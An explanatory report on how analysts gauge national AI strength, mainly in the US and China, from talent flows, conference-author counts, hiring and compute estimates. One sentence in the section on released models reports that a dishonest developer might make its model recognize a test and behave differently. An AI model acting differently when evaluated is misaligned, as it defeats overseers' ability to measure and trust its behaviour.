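# AI talent flows and hiring patterns as indicators of the strength of national AI programs

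## What is being estimated, and what traces people leave

Talent data are records of where AI researchers and engineers trained, where they work, where they move and who is trying to hire them. Governments, think tanks and intelligence analysts use these records, alongside figures on chips, data centers and spending, to judge how strong another country's AI program is. Most of this work concerns the United States and China.

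An analyst in Washington who wants to know how good Chinese AI is, or one in Beijing who wants to know the same about American AI, cannot walk into the laboratory, read the training logs and count the staff. In July 2025, the US government's AI Action Plan recommended that agencies monitor "foreign frontier AI projects that may have national security implications". A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general ability reached at its date. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) called that monitoring critical. Spies and intercepts supply some of the evidence, but a good deal of it is public. Stanford HAI's *Re-Imagining Espionage in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* argues that analysts should now begin with open sources and then see how the secret material fits.

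### Three separate questions

If a country's laboratories release their models, anyone can test what those models can do today, such as how well they write code. Talent data are a poor substitute for a direct test, so they are useful for estimating a country's present strength only where its best models are unreleased.

No test can measure what a country will be able to do in AI some years from now, so analysts rely on inputs. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), from the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, is a typical attempt. It combines funding, regulation, talent, the spread of the technology, model performance and computing capacity, and concludes that China is unlikely to overtake the United States in a lasting way by 2030, the date China has set itself. People matter a great deal to such forecasts because they take a long time to train. A student who finishes a first degree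 this year may be leading a research team in eight years.

One question is whether the country has a hidden program. Michael Kuiken, a member of the congressionally chartered U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, said of China's AI developers in May 2025, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain," and added that Americans should always assume so (The Washington Times, 2025). This assumption is defensible as a rule for cautious planning, but it is flawed as an estimate because no evidence could raise or lower it.

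Evidence about a country's open AI program can be nearly worthless for judging whether it also has a hidden one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for arms-control inspectors, separating the task of checking that known data centers do what their owners declare from that of checking that nobody has an undeclared data center. In data on people, an open program shows up as papers and job vacancies, while a hidden one may show up only as a gap, such as a group of authors who used to publish together and have stopped.

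### Inputs and their traces

Building a frontier model takes people, computing power (compute), data and money. Which matters most is disputed. Anthropic, the American AI company, calls compute the most important ingredient. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, treats the rivalry over models as essentially a rivalry over talent. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists compute, algorithms and data as the drivers of progress. People belong on that list as the source of the algorithms.

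The inputs also differ in how visible they are to outsiders. Scher judges that chips and data centers are the only input with a notable physical footprint. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how the research group Epoch AI combines satellite images with building permits to follow large American sites. Chips also leave sales records, and according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), outsiders can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the company that owns them. Training data leave very little trace, but money leaves a trail of purchases, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes following to find covert projects.

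AI workers take up no more room than other office workers, but unlike chips, they advertise themselves, because a research career depends on being known. They are also few enough to watch, though how few depends on the definition. Scher's estimates range from thousands, counting only technical staff at frontier companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer, with tens of thousands as a reasonable middle. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the number of experts able to contribute to frontier models, chip design or chip manufacture at hundreds to thousands.

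Their public traces are of six main sorts.

| Trace | Who records it | When an outsider can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Conferences, journals, preprint servers | Months after the work; a year or more for national totals |
| Contributor lists | The developer of the model | With the model's technical paper |
| Career profiles | The employee, on a networking site; data firms then collect the profiles | Whenever the employee gets round to an update |
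| Visas | The host country's government | Weeks to months later, mostly as totals |
| Job advertisements | The employer and the job site | The same day, before anyone has started work |
| Recruitment notices from state and military institutions | The institution, on its own site or a government portal | The same day; a notice may vanish after the deadline |

Papers are the richest of these traces and among the slowest to become usable. Researchers submitted papers to the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, in May of that year. The conference met in December, and the Carnegie Endowment published its count of where the authors came from and where they worked on September 23, 2026, about sixteen months after submission. Broader totals lag further. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), which appeared in June, had to use country-by-country publication figures for 2023. Some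 of this delay is avoidable, because the list of accepted papers is public long before anyone tabulates it. An analyst who tabulates it directly gains most of a year.

A contributor list names the people who built a particular model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 names for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. These figures are not directly comparable, because each company decides who counts as a contributor, and the GPT-4 list omits the Microsoft staff who designed the infrastructure. A list comes too late to warn of the model it describes, but analysts can use it to decide whose job moves to follow for signs of the next one.

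Career profiles cover far more people. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses about 535 million employment records from 58 countries and classes a job as AI work if its title or description contains any of 213 terms. The records run to 2024, but the study stops at 2022 because coverage of job moves deteriorates after that. This seriously limits the use of profiles as a warning, since the data are worst for the most recent years, which matter most. Li and colleagues also caution that profiles may represent firms, sectors and countries unevenly.

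Visa statistics come from governments and are hard for a foreign rival to tamper with, but they are coarse. The US State Department publishes counts by nationality and visa class, which don't distinguish machine learning students from those in other fields.

Job advertisements and recruitment notices are the fastest of the six traces, but they show whom employers want to hire, not whom they employ. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) measures a firm's AI talent by the share of AI posts among all its online advertisements, and so measures people the firm does not yet have. The definitions are also broad. Under the Our World in Data rule that *AI Sovereignty* reproduces, a vacancy is an AI job if it asks for a single AI skill, and "robotics" is one of the skills. Coverage is incomplete as well. *Prompt Engineer* (2025), for example, uses LinkedIn data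 from one day, April 7, 2025, and LinkedIn does not carry every vacancy.

### What makes an indicator good

An indicator should come early. Its lead time is the interval between when somebody could first have read it and when the capability became public. If a researcher moves in March but the move doesn't reach a database until November, eight months of lead time are lost. People can also overlook information that is already available. As IAPS notes, many policymakers seemed to be caught off guard by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, although some open sources had been commenting on the company's significance.

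An indicator should also miss few real advances and raise few false alarms, which are signals with no advance behind them. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency's modeling standards aim for roughly a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material, which means accepting that about one in ten will be missed. Talent data have no agreed target of this kind. Setting one would require a list of past AI breakthroughs that records whether the people involved had moved before each one.

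Finally, an indicator should be hard to manipulate. Posting a false vacancy takes almost no effort, far less than getting a false paper past the reviewers of a leading conference. Such easy deception is likely to become even easier. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will flood the information environment with disinformation and noise.

Misses and false alarms combine into a single figure, the likelihood ratio: how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. CIA analysts experimented with this decades ago. *Bayes Theorem for Analysis*, a CIA article on the method, calls the ratio a judgment of the evidence's "diagnosticity". In the experiment it describes, the analysts supplied only that ratio for each new item, and a machine carried the running odds forward. The rule is

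posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose an analyst estimates a 10% chance that a laboratory will release a frontier model within a year. The laboratory then triples its advertisements for engineers who can manage very large training runs. The analyst estimates from past cases that 60% of laboratories about to release a frontier model recruit like this beforehand, compared with 20% of other laboratories. Such recruiting is therefore three times as likely when a release is coming, so the analyst multiplies the original odds of 1 to 9 by 3. The new odds are 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%.

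Fairly good evidence has therefore raised the estimate, but it is still rather low. The starting point matters as much as the evidence. Arbital's *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule* applies the same ratio of 3 to a prior of 20% and arrives at 43%. If every laboratory in the industry is hiring, the figures might be 60% and 55%. The ratio is then about 1.1, which raises the 10% to just under 11%, so the analyst learns almost nothing from even a striking chart of vacancies.

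The absence of a hiring burst is also evidence. With the original figures, 40% of laboratories close to a release show no burst, compared with 80% of the rest, so the likelihood ratio is one half and the probability that a laboratory is close to a release falls from 10% to about 5%. This inference is weaker for a hidden program, because a state competent at secrecy would place no advertisements whether or not it had such a program, which moves the ratio towards 1.

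Double counting is a particular risk with talent data. A vacancy, the profile of the engineer who fills it and the visa that engineer needed are three records of one hire. Treating them as independent evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise a prior probability of 10% to 75% from a single hire.

The method has other limits. Zlotnick observes in *A Theorem for Prediction*, another of the CIA papers, that evidence seldom settles the case for one hypothesis and usually only makes it more or less probable. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, also from the CIA, records reservations about the method and reports that the Middle East, the most complex subject studied, was the least satisfying to analyze this way. The weak point in the example above is the pair of percentages. There have been few sudden national advances in AI from which to estimate them, so in practice they are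 informed guesses, though writing them down at least lets critics see what to challenge.

### Stock and flow, origin and workplace

A stock is the number of people in a place on a given date, and a flow is the number who move during a period. Talent trackers also separate a researcher's country of work from their country of origin, which is where they earned their first degree, regardless of citizenship. A Malaysian who took a bachelor's degree in Beijing is therefore counted as originating in China.

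Suppose a researcher, Lin, finishes a first degree in Beijing in 2016, completes a doctorate in Pittsburgh in 2022, and founds a company in Beijing in 2023. A 2021 count would include Lin in the American stock, with Chinese origin. A 2024 count would include Lin in the Chinese stock, which raises China's retention rate, the share of researchers originating in a country who work there now. A classmate who never left Beijing would have the same 2024 entry, with China as both origin and workplace, although Lin brought home six years' experience of American laboratories. Only flow data distinguish the two, because they record Lin's move out and move back and so identify Lin as a returnee. Even a very large flow dataset can miss Lin altogether. For example, Li and colleagues include only moves between publicly listed firms headquartered in the same market, and their markets are the United States,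 Europe and Southeast Asia.

Flows can provide information that headcounts lack. In the same study, a one-standard-deviation rise in a firm's centrality in the network of AI job moves was associated with a market valuation about 2.3% higher a year later, after controlling for workforce size. Valuation is only an indirect measure of technical ability, and good prospects may attract both engineers and investors, so the result supports looking at flows but doesn't show that they predict better models.

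The distinction also matters for reading headline figures. The Carnegie Endowment found that 57% of NeurIPS authors in 2025 had China as their country of origin and 41% worked there, while for the United States the shares were 13% and 34%. It reports a net American gain of 2,145 researchers "in 2025" and a net Chinese loss of 1,729. The American figure is very probably a difference between two stocks built up over whole careers, rather than one year's migration, because the sample was a little over 10,000 authors and the gap between 34% and 13% of that is about 2,100 people. Someone who moved to the United States in 2009 counts as much as someone who moved last spring. By this measure, China could go on showing a net loss for years after more of its researchers had begun coming home than leaving.

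## Three views: watch the people, watch the computing power, or rely on neither alone

Analysts who know these pitfalls still disagree about how useful researcher counts are. Some think people are the earliest sign of what a country will be able to do in AI. Others trust compute more, because outsiders can count chips and buildings. A third group treats both as inputs, each useful for different questions, and gives more weight to the models a country releases.

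### People as the earlier sign

The case for watching people rests on the role of researchers in building models. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, divides AI into five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of the Carnegie Endowment think elite researchers drive progress at the model layer, so they equate the rivalry over models with a rivalry over talent. They also call talent a "quantifiable input", and they have kept the same method across editions of their tracker, which lets them compare results from different years. Their sample of NeurIPS authors includes people who work on making models run on less computation, compressing them and transferring knowledge from one model to another. A laboratory short of chips needs these skills most, so a chip count alone would underrate a country that is strong in them.

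Researchers take years to train, so many of those who will lead a country's teams in the early 2030s have already begun to publish. A government can do little to speed up their training by spending more, whereas a company with money and a willing seller can get chips within months.

Researchers who change employers also take with them know-how that their papers seldom include, such as which attempts failed, which settings kept a training run stable and which faults stopped it. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) counts "knowledge inside people's heads" among the sources of national power and describes it as uniquely portable. It traces the careers of the researchers named on five DeepSeek papers, more than half of whom had never left China to study or work, and concludes that export controls and spending on computing cannot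 meet such a challenge by themselves. Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI’s Talent Base* (2025), a shorter version for policymakers, adds that public debate about DeepSeek focused more on training data and computing power than on people.

Zegart and Johnston call DeepSeek an "early-warning indicator", meaning that its success is a sign of a wider erosion of the American advantage in talent. Their study gave no warning of DeepSeek's R1 model, which was released in January 2025, because they collected their data in February and published in April.

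Finally, this view holds that chips are of little use without people who know how to keep thousands of them working on one problem. In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Dylan Patel, founder of the hardware analysis firm SemiAnalysis, wrote that an "extremely talented small team" had made up for much of Moonshot's shortage of compute, according to The Decoder. But the example also exposes a difficulty for this view, because a small team barely changes a national count of authors, and Patel identified this one as exceptional only after the model had appeared.

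### Computing power as the more reliable sign

Advocates of watching compute point out that models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. Epoch AI argues that more capacity at a single site makes it easier to train more capable models. The record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. More efficient methods can reduce the computation that a given level of ability requires, which is a known source of error in judging ability from compute. But Baker and colleagues maintain that frontier AI has remained an industrial undertaking despite advances such as DeepSeek's R1.

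They define large-scale AI work as using thousands of high-end chips for several months, and note that frontier developers were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips by early 2025. An operation of that size needs a very large chip order, a building to house the chips and enough power to run them.

Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that compute is easier to control than data or algorithms because it is a physical asset. Baker and colleagues considered tracking electric power or algorithms but preferred chips, because the alternatives have broader uses. A hundred megawatts could power a steelworks, whereas specialized AI chips have few uses besides AI.

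Both works, however, are about verifying treaties. Under a treaty, the inspected country declares its data centers and may accept monitoring devices inside them. Intelligence analysts lack that cooperation, and Harack and colleagues say that without it one state cannot reliably learn in detail about another's computations. The claim that compute can be counted is therefore stronger for inspectors than for rivals.

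Compute affects future strength as well as present strength. Lennart Heim, one of Baker's coauthors, wrote in May 2025 that an advantage in compute "compounds into a broader economic advantage over time" (quoted in Hanso 2025). The Council on Foreign Relations expects China's shortage of AI chips to worsen as its demand grows. The Council calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

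Moonshot, whose small team Patel praised, also provides some of the best recent evidence for this view. On November 19, 2026, a US rule took effect that requires licenses before Chinese companies can use large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centers. A week later, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, expects to need at least twice as long if it loses its chips abroad. Because the staff would stay the same and only the chip supply would change, this case comes close to isolating the effect of computing power.

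It is still a forecast, and it comes from the newspaper's unnamed sources. Another cause of delay is that OpenAI and Anthropic have been making distillation harder, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Z.AI, a second Chinese developer, has missed the planned date for its next flagship model, and one of the newspaper's sources attributes the delay partly to these defenses. The same source says the chip rule could push the release into 2027. If Moonshot's releases slow down, an analyst will have trouble telling how much of the delay came from chips.

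### How analysts estimate compute

Analysts can estimate a country's compute from chip sales, from the buildings that house the chips, or from how much AI people use.

An estimate from sales starts with the revenue that a chip maker reports and divides it by the average price of a chip. A reported Google order for 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, worth about $15 billion, implies a price of $37,500 each, for example. Chips differ greatly in speed, so the analyst then converts them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia chip:

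H100-equivalents = Σ (revenue ÷ price) × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100),

where the sum runs over all types of chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses this unit too, but cautions that peak speed alone is an incomplete measure.

Epoch AI then estimates who owns the chips. It starts with Nvidia's statements that roughly half of its data center revenue comes from the largest cloud companies, and divides that half among them using financial analysts' estimates. It checks the result against each company's capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11%, Nvidia chips would have taken up a shrinking part of Meta's budget in 2025, during a boom in AI construction, so Epoch raised the share to about 13%. For China, it counts Nvidia's revenue from chips designed for the Chinese market and assigns all of Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese customers. Huawei's output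 is uncertain. SemiAnalysis puts it at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, but notes that many of the chips made by its manufacturer, SMIC, are defective.

That method does not explicitly model smuggled chips, which matter a great deal for China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into the country through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of all the compute in China. Customs records give some independent support for large-scale smuggling. In 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

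Satellite images allow a separate estimate. According to FAS, analysts look for a very large building with a flat, often pale roof, near lots full of electrical transformers, rows of backup generators and cooling equipment with visible fans. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. The cooling equipment is the most useful evidence, because nearly all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat. Analysts count the chillers and cooling towers and estimate the site's power from how much heat they can remove. They then divide that by the power each chip needs, with an allowance for everything else in the building, to get an approximate number of chips.

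Epoch's cooling method gave a range of about 200 to 500 megawatts for Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, compared with a published figure of 300. The FAS analyst used the electrical equipment to estimate part of the supply more closely. The local utility had published an image that labeled a planned substation as 150 megawatts. Another substation nearby was about the same size, so the analyst inferred that it could also supply about 150, which matched the additional power the utility had announced for the site. This inference depended on a figure that the utility chose to publish, and an analyst studying a Chinese site may have no comparable figure.

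Images can also show that owners' claims are wrong. The Emirati company Khazna announced on April 21, 2025, that the steel structures of its data center at Ajman were complete. An image from April 3 shows a building with unfinished foundations, and what look like the steel structures were only nearing completion around August. But an image of a finished building does not show which chips are inside or how heavily they are used. Heim and Konstantin Pilz made this objection in late 2024, and FAS accepts much of it, recommending imagery for following construction and making broad estimates of capacity. Finding an unknown data center this way is much harder, since many large buildings look alike from above and small sites may have no distinctive features.

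Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* combines these steps for a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, China, which Epoch tracks building by building.

| Date | What the images showed | Estimated compute (H100-equivalents) | Estimated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Workers clearing the land | 0 | None |
| June 2025 | Building 1 complete, with fans turning | 19,000 | 42 MW |
| May 2026 | Building 4 complete, with fans turning and cars outside | 41,000 | 87 MW |
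| August 2026 | Building 5 complete, with fans turning | 81,000 | 170 MW |

Epoch tells working buildings from finished but idle ones by looking for the smears of color that moving fans leave in satellite images. It gets the dates and cooling capacity from the images, and the type of chip from company disclosures and what was available at the time. The images can't show how full the racks are. Epoch assumes they are about 76% full, a rate reported for the surrounding district, so its forecast counts 76,000 chips for a sixth building that can reportedly hold 100,000. If the true rate were 50%, that building's contribution would fall by about a third.

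The Horinger record weakens the claim that only tracking people gives early warning. Twenty months passed between the clearing of the land and the first working building, and Epoch allows about two years from the start of a building's shell to full operation. The record also supports a forecast of the site's relative size. Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world, and Epoch expects it to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. If the world record keeps doubling every seven months, Horinger will then have less than 3% of the largest data center's capacity.

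The third method works backward from demand. ChinaTalk estimates how many chips China needs to run the AI it uses, then divides by the share of installed chips operating at any moment. That share is contested. ChinaTalk's central estimate is 20%, with a range of 10% to 30%, and a change of one percentage point moves the total by about 186,000 H100-equivalents. The total is three times as large at 10% as at 30%.

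Compute data are thus least certain for China, the country American analysts most want to measure. The Federal Reserve (2026) tells readers to treat its Chinese figures, which cover only verified systems, as lower bounds. It leaves China out of its chart of planned construction.

Counts of a country's chips can also miss the computing power it uses abroad. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate omits chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries, and since September 2026 the group has tracked who uses compute separately from who owns it (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). The Moonshot report supports the compute view because losing its overseas chips would apparently halve the company's pace. But it also undermines that view, because a count of the chips inside China would have missed all of them.

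### Neither alone

How much AI ability a country gets from its researchers and chips also depends on its methods, its training data and what it can take from others, none of which headcounts or chip counts measure. The clearest case is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. A developer that distills an American model benefits indirectly from American researchers and chips. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents, which found increasingly sophisticated use of this technique. The recruitment notices are talent data, but they were useful here for their descriptions of the work, since a count of them would not have revealed distillation.

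On this view, the two inputs also measure different things. Talent data bear on whether a country can keep coming up with new methods, while compute data bear on how large a model it can train, how often, and how many people can use the result. The two can diverge widely, as they did with Kimi K3. Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that within days of the release, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing power to meet demand. The company could build a model close to the frontier but could not serve everyone who wanted it. Describing China only as "ahead" or "behind" would leave out half of this.

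A released model, by contrast, allows a direct test of present strength. Fortune (2026) reported that Moonshot's own benchmark results placed K3 among the top three models and that one independent ranking put it first. Many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to come so close for another six months. Elon Musk had suggested the first quarter of 2027. Both men run AI companies and presumably know a good deal about chips and researchers, yet K3 arrived sooner than they expected. Observers also drew inferences about people and methods from K3's performance. Fortune quoted the verdict that China's AI ecosystem was "probably much better than people thought", and Anastasios Angelopoulos, who heads the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that K3 challenged the belief that Chinese open models advance merely by distilling American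 ones.

When there is no model to test, people who hold this view combine whatever evidence they have. Harack and colleagues say satellites and intelligence work reveal only the "broad shape" of another state's activities, such as its investment in compute or power. They consider every tool imperfect and recommend combining tools so that one makes up for another's weaknesses. FAS also says analysts should not use satellite images alone.

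Combining talent data with compute data helps only if the two err in different ways, and sometimes they err in the same way. If a Chinese company opened a laboratory in Singapore and rented chips there, its staff and chips would both count toward Singapore, and both indicators would understate China's AI program.

### How each side answers the others

Those who watch people can argue that ability doesn't closely follow compute. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, yet Chinese models are not as far behind as that gap would suggest. This argument has some force, but the figures compare whole countries, and a single Chinese laboratory may have a larger share of its country's chips than an American one does. Many chips also serve users rather than train models. Those who watch people can also argue that testing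 released models measures what a team could do some months ago, and that the country's chance of doing it again depends on the team staying together.

The strongest compute-side objection to the talent view is that a large pool of researchers does not show when a breakthrough will come. China already had many authors at leading conferences in 2022, more than two years before R1. If an analyst would have seen the same pool whether or not a breakthrough was near, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the observation should barely change the forecast. The objection is weaker when a country has almost no experienced AI researchers, because such a country is very unlikely to build a frontier model by itself. Talent data may therefore be more useful for ruling out frontier programs than for predicting them.

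Advocates of tracking computing power also have a strong argument against relying on released models, since a state can keep its best ones to itself. Baker and colleagues note that checking public products would miss systems that are never released, such as those built for cyberattacks or disinformation. A dishonest developer might also recognize a test and make its model behave differently, though they think tests may be hard to recognize. And a model's release comes too late to serve as a warning, while the data center that trained it had to exist beforehand.

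Defenders of testing can accept these points about hidden programs and still argue that tests help predict timing. When a developer publishes a major model every six months, as Moonshot usually has, an analyst can measure each one and extend the trend. Such a forecast will miss sudden jumps, but the forecasters K3 proved wrong had data on talent and compute as well as the record of earlier models.

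### Where the views part

Several of these disagreements are about facts, including whether counts identify the right people. Ma and Yang regard NeurIPS authors as the elite of the field, but some of the engineers who matter most to a company may publish nothing. Lists of a model's contributors can instead include too many people. DeepSeek's list for its V3 model includes 30 data annotators and 17 business and compliance staff. Databases can also confuse people who share a name. The American affiliations that Zegart and Johnston give for DeepSeek's authors include Pfizer and Boston Children's Hospital, which seem more likely to have employed namesakes than language model researchers. If errors like these are common, the case for measuring national AI programs by their talent is much weaker.

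The views also differ on whether movement and hiring provide information of their own. Zegart and Johnston treat a researcher's return to China as a transfer of knowledge, which makes the flow of researchers more revealing than the number in each country. But people also move for reasons unrelated to how strong their destination is in AI. Ma and Yang suggest that a growing share of Chinese graduates stay in China because the AI industry there has more jobs and because tighter US visa rules make leaving harder. Both leave China with more researchers, but only the first is evidence of a stronger industry. Researchers may also go where they can get chips. If the chips usually come first, talent data will lag behind compute data and won't provide an earlier sign of a program's strength.

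The camps also disagree about secrecy. Harack and colleagues pessimistically assume that developers will be able to train a large model across several distant data centers with little loss of efficiency, which would remove the need for one conspicuous site. Small purchases are even harder to detect. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report of a contract for 32 servers containing chips that the United States bans from sale to China. Moonshot disputes the documents. Researchers can stop publishing and delete their profiles, but they can still talk. Three of the six methods in Baker and colleagues' verification scheme depend on staff, through whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work, while satellite images have only a supplementary role. This gives some support to watching people, though as witnesses, because one engineer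 who talks could expose a program that no headcount would detect.

Past cases should show which evidence came first, if analysts ignore explanations that became obvious only after the model appeared. They should compare how specific each warning was as well as how early it came. A generation of good graduates may appear ten years before a breakthrough and a data center two years before, but analysts cannot tell from the graduates which laboratory to watch, or whether the breakthrough will come in the third year or the tenth.

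The talent view depends on people doing the research. If AI agents take over a growing part of it, a laboratory could in effect enlarge its research staff by buying chips, and compute data would begin to measure labor as well as equipment. Human judgment about what to work on might also become more valuable, in which case a dozen exceptional researchers would matter more than they do now, and several thousand competent ones less. A national count of conference authors would not show either change.

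## What counts of conference authors measure

The counts of AI researchers by country that analysts quote most often come from one series of studies. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute, started the series by counting authors at the 2018 NeurIPS conference and repeated the count for 2019 and 2022. After MacroPolo closed in 2025, the Carnegie Endowment's China center applied the method to the 2025 conference and called the result version 3.0. The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* reports a separate count of the same conference.

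### From accepted papers to national shares

Analysts start with the papers a conference accepted in a given year. NeurIPS rejects about three-quarters of submissions, so MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) calls the accepted authors roughly the top 20% of AI research talent. These authors wrote the best-reviewed fifth or quarter of the papers submitted to one conference, which does not necessarily place them in the top fifth of everyone who works on AI.

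Tracing thousands of careers by hand is slow, so the analyst draws a sample. For each person in it, the analyst looks up three facts: where the person took a first degree, where they went to graduate school and who employs them now. The analyst then assigns each institution to a country and works out each country's retention rate and two shares:

origin share = people with a first degree from the country ÷ everyone in the sample

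workplace share = people working in the country ÷ everyone in the sample

Small coding decisions change the results. MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), which covered the 2018 conference, placed each employer in the country of its headquarters, so a researcher at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory counted as working for an American institution. MacroPolo's *America’s Got AI Talent* (2020) used headquarters in one chart and the researcher's physical location in another. Graduate students count as working wherever they study. A first-year doctoral student in Pittsburgh and a senior scientist at Google each add one to the American total, although the student matters more to what the country may be able to do later than to what it can do now.

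The earliest samples were small. For the 2018 conference, MacroPolo identified 1,087 authors with Chinese surnames from a list of 3,824, traced a random 69 of them, and estimated that about a quarter of all the authors were Chinese-born. It gave a margin of error of 7.8 points, which fits the share of the surname group who came from China. The finding that 59% of the Chinese-born authors worked at American institutions has a wider margin, about 12 points, because it comes from only about 60 people. The finding that most of those who went to graduate school in the United States stayed there comes from 14 people, 11 of whom had stayed, and MacroPolo gave it a margin of 22 points.

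### What the editions found

The 2019 edition, which the Paulson Institute credits to Matt Sheehan and Ishan Banerjee, was the first full tracker. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) puts the 2019 sample at 675 researchers. Version 3.0 is far larger. It draws on the 2025 conference, which accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. The Carnegie team used AI tools to trace about 40% of these authors, or 10,280 according to 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article by Damien Ma, one of the tracker's two authors. The Economist sampled 600 papers, which had almost 4,000 authors.

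| Conference and count | People traced | Work in China | Work in US | First degree in China | First degree in US | Retention, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, MacroPolo | 675 | 11% | 59% | 29% | 20% | 34% |
| 2022, earlier figures | A small random sample | 28% | 42% | 47% | | 58% |
| 2022, as given in version 3.0 | A small random sample | 27% | 46% | 46% | | 57% |
| 2025, Carnegie Endowment | 10,280 | 41% | 34% | 57% | 13% | 69% |
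| 2025, The Economist | Almost 4,000 | 37% | 32% | 51% | 12% | 68% |

China leads as a place of work in both counts for 2025, by five points in one and six or seven in the other. A third count, which uses no sampling, confirms the order. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025), in *From Beijing to San Francisco*, tallied the institutions on every accepted paper, and Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) report in a companion piece that China had overtaken every other region as the largest contributor. The trend extends beyond NeurIPS. The Association for Computing Machinery, a New York society that publishes across computer science, told The Wire China for *The AI Science Separation* (2026) that 40% of its articles in 2025 had corresponding authors based in China, double the share in 2020.

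The American share of NeurIPS authors has fallen, but their number has not. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019, 2,671 in 2022 and 5,823 in 2025. If the number of authors grew in step with the number of papers, the United States had about 60% more NeurIPS authors in 2025 than in 2022, while China had more than three times as many. The same growth has made "top-tier" a broader label, which now covers more than 25,000 people a year, up from fewer than 4,000 in 2018.

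The Economist projects that if the trend of the past decade continues, top researchers based in China could outnumber those based in America by two to one by 2028. Extending the figures in a straight line gives about that ratio, but China's gains have already slowed. The share of top researchers working in China rose by 17 percentage points between 2019 and 2022, and by 9 to 14 points over the next three years, depending on the count. China's retention rate rose by about 24 points in the first period and about 10 in the second. Retention can't keep rising at the earlier pace because it can't pass 100%, and even the United States keeps only 89%.

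Version 3.0 puts South Korea's retention rate at 77% and Europe's at 60%. The Korean institute KAIST rose twelve places to third in the ranking of institutions, two Singaporean universities entered the top twenty, and ETH Zurich and Oxford dropped out of the list. India's share of researchers fell by two percentage points. Trackers have usually sampled too few people from smaller countries to support findings like these. MacroPolo's *Regional Dives* warns that its sample for the whole Middle East had fewer than 35 people. In a sample of 35, an estimated share of 50% has a margin of error of nearly 17 percentage points either way.

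### Two sets of figures for 2022

The table has two rows for the same conference. In December 2025, Sheehan and Zhuang wrote that Chinese institutions had 28% of the 2022 authors and American institutions had 42%. Nine months later, version 3.0 put the 2022 shares at 27% for Chinese institutions and 46% for American ones. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reported them as 27.1% and 46.4%.

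The most likely cause is a change in how the analysts assigned employers to countries. If the older figures used each researcher's physical location and the newer ones used the employer's headquarters, researchers at American companies' foreign offices would now count toward the American share, raising it by several points. China's share would dip slightly, mainly because of American laboratories in Beijing, and Europe's would fall more, because Google and others employ many researchers there. The two rows show the same American rise and slight Chinese dip.

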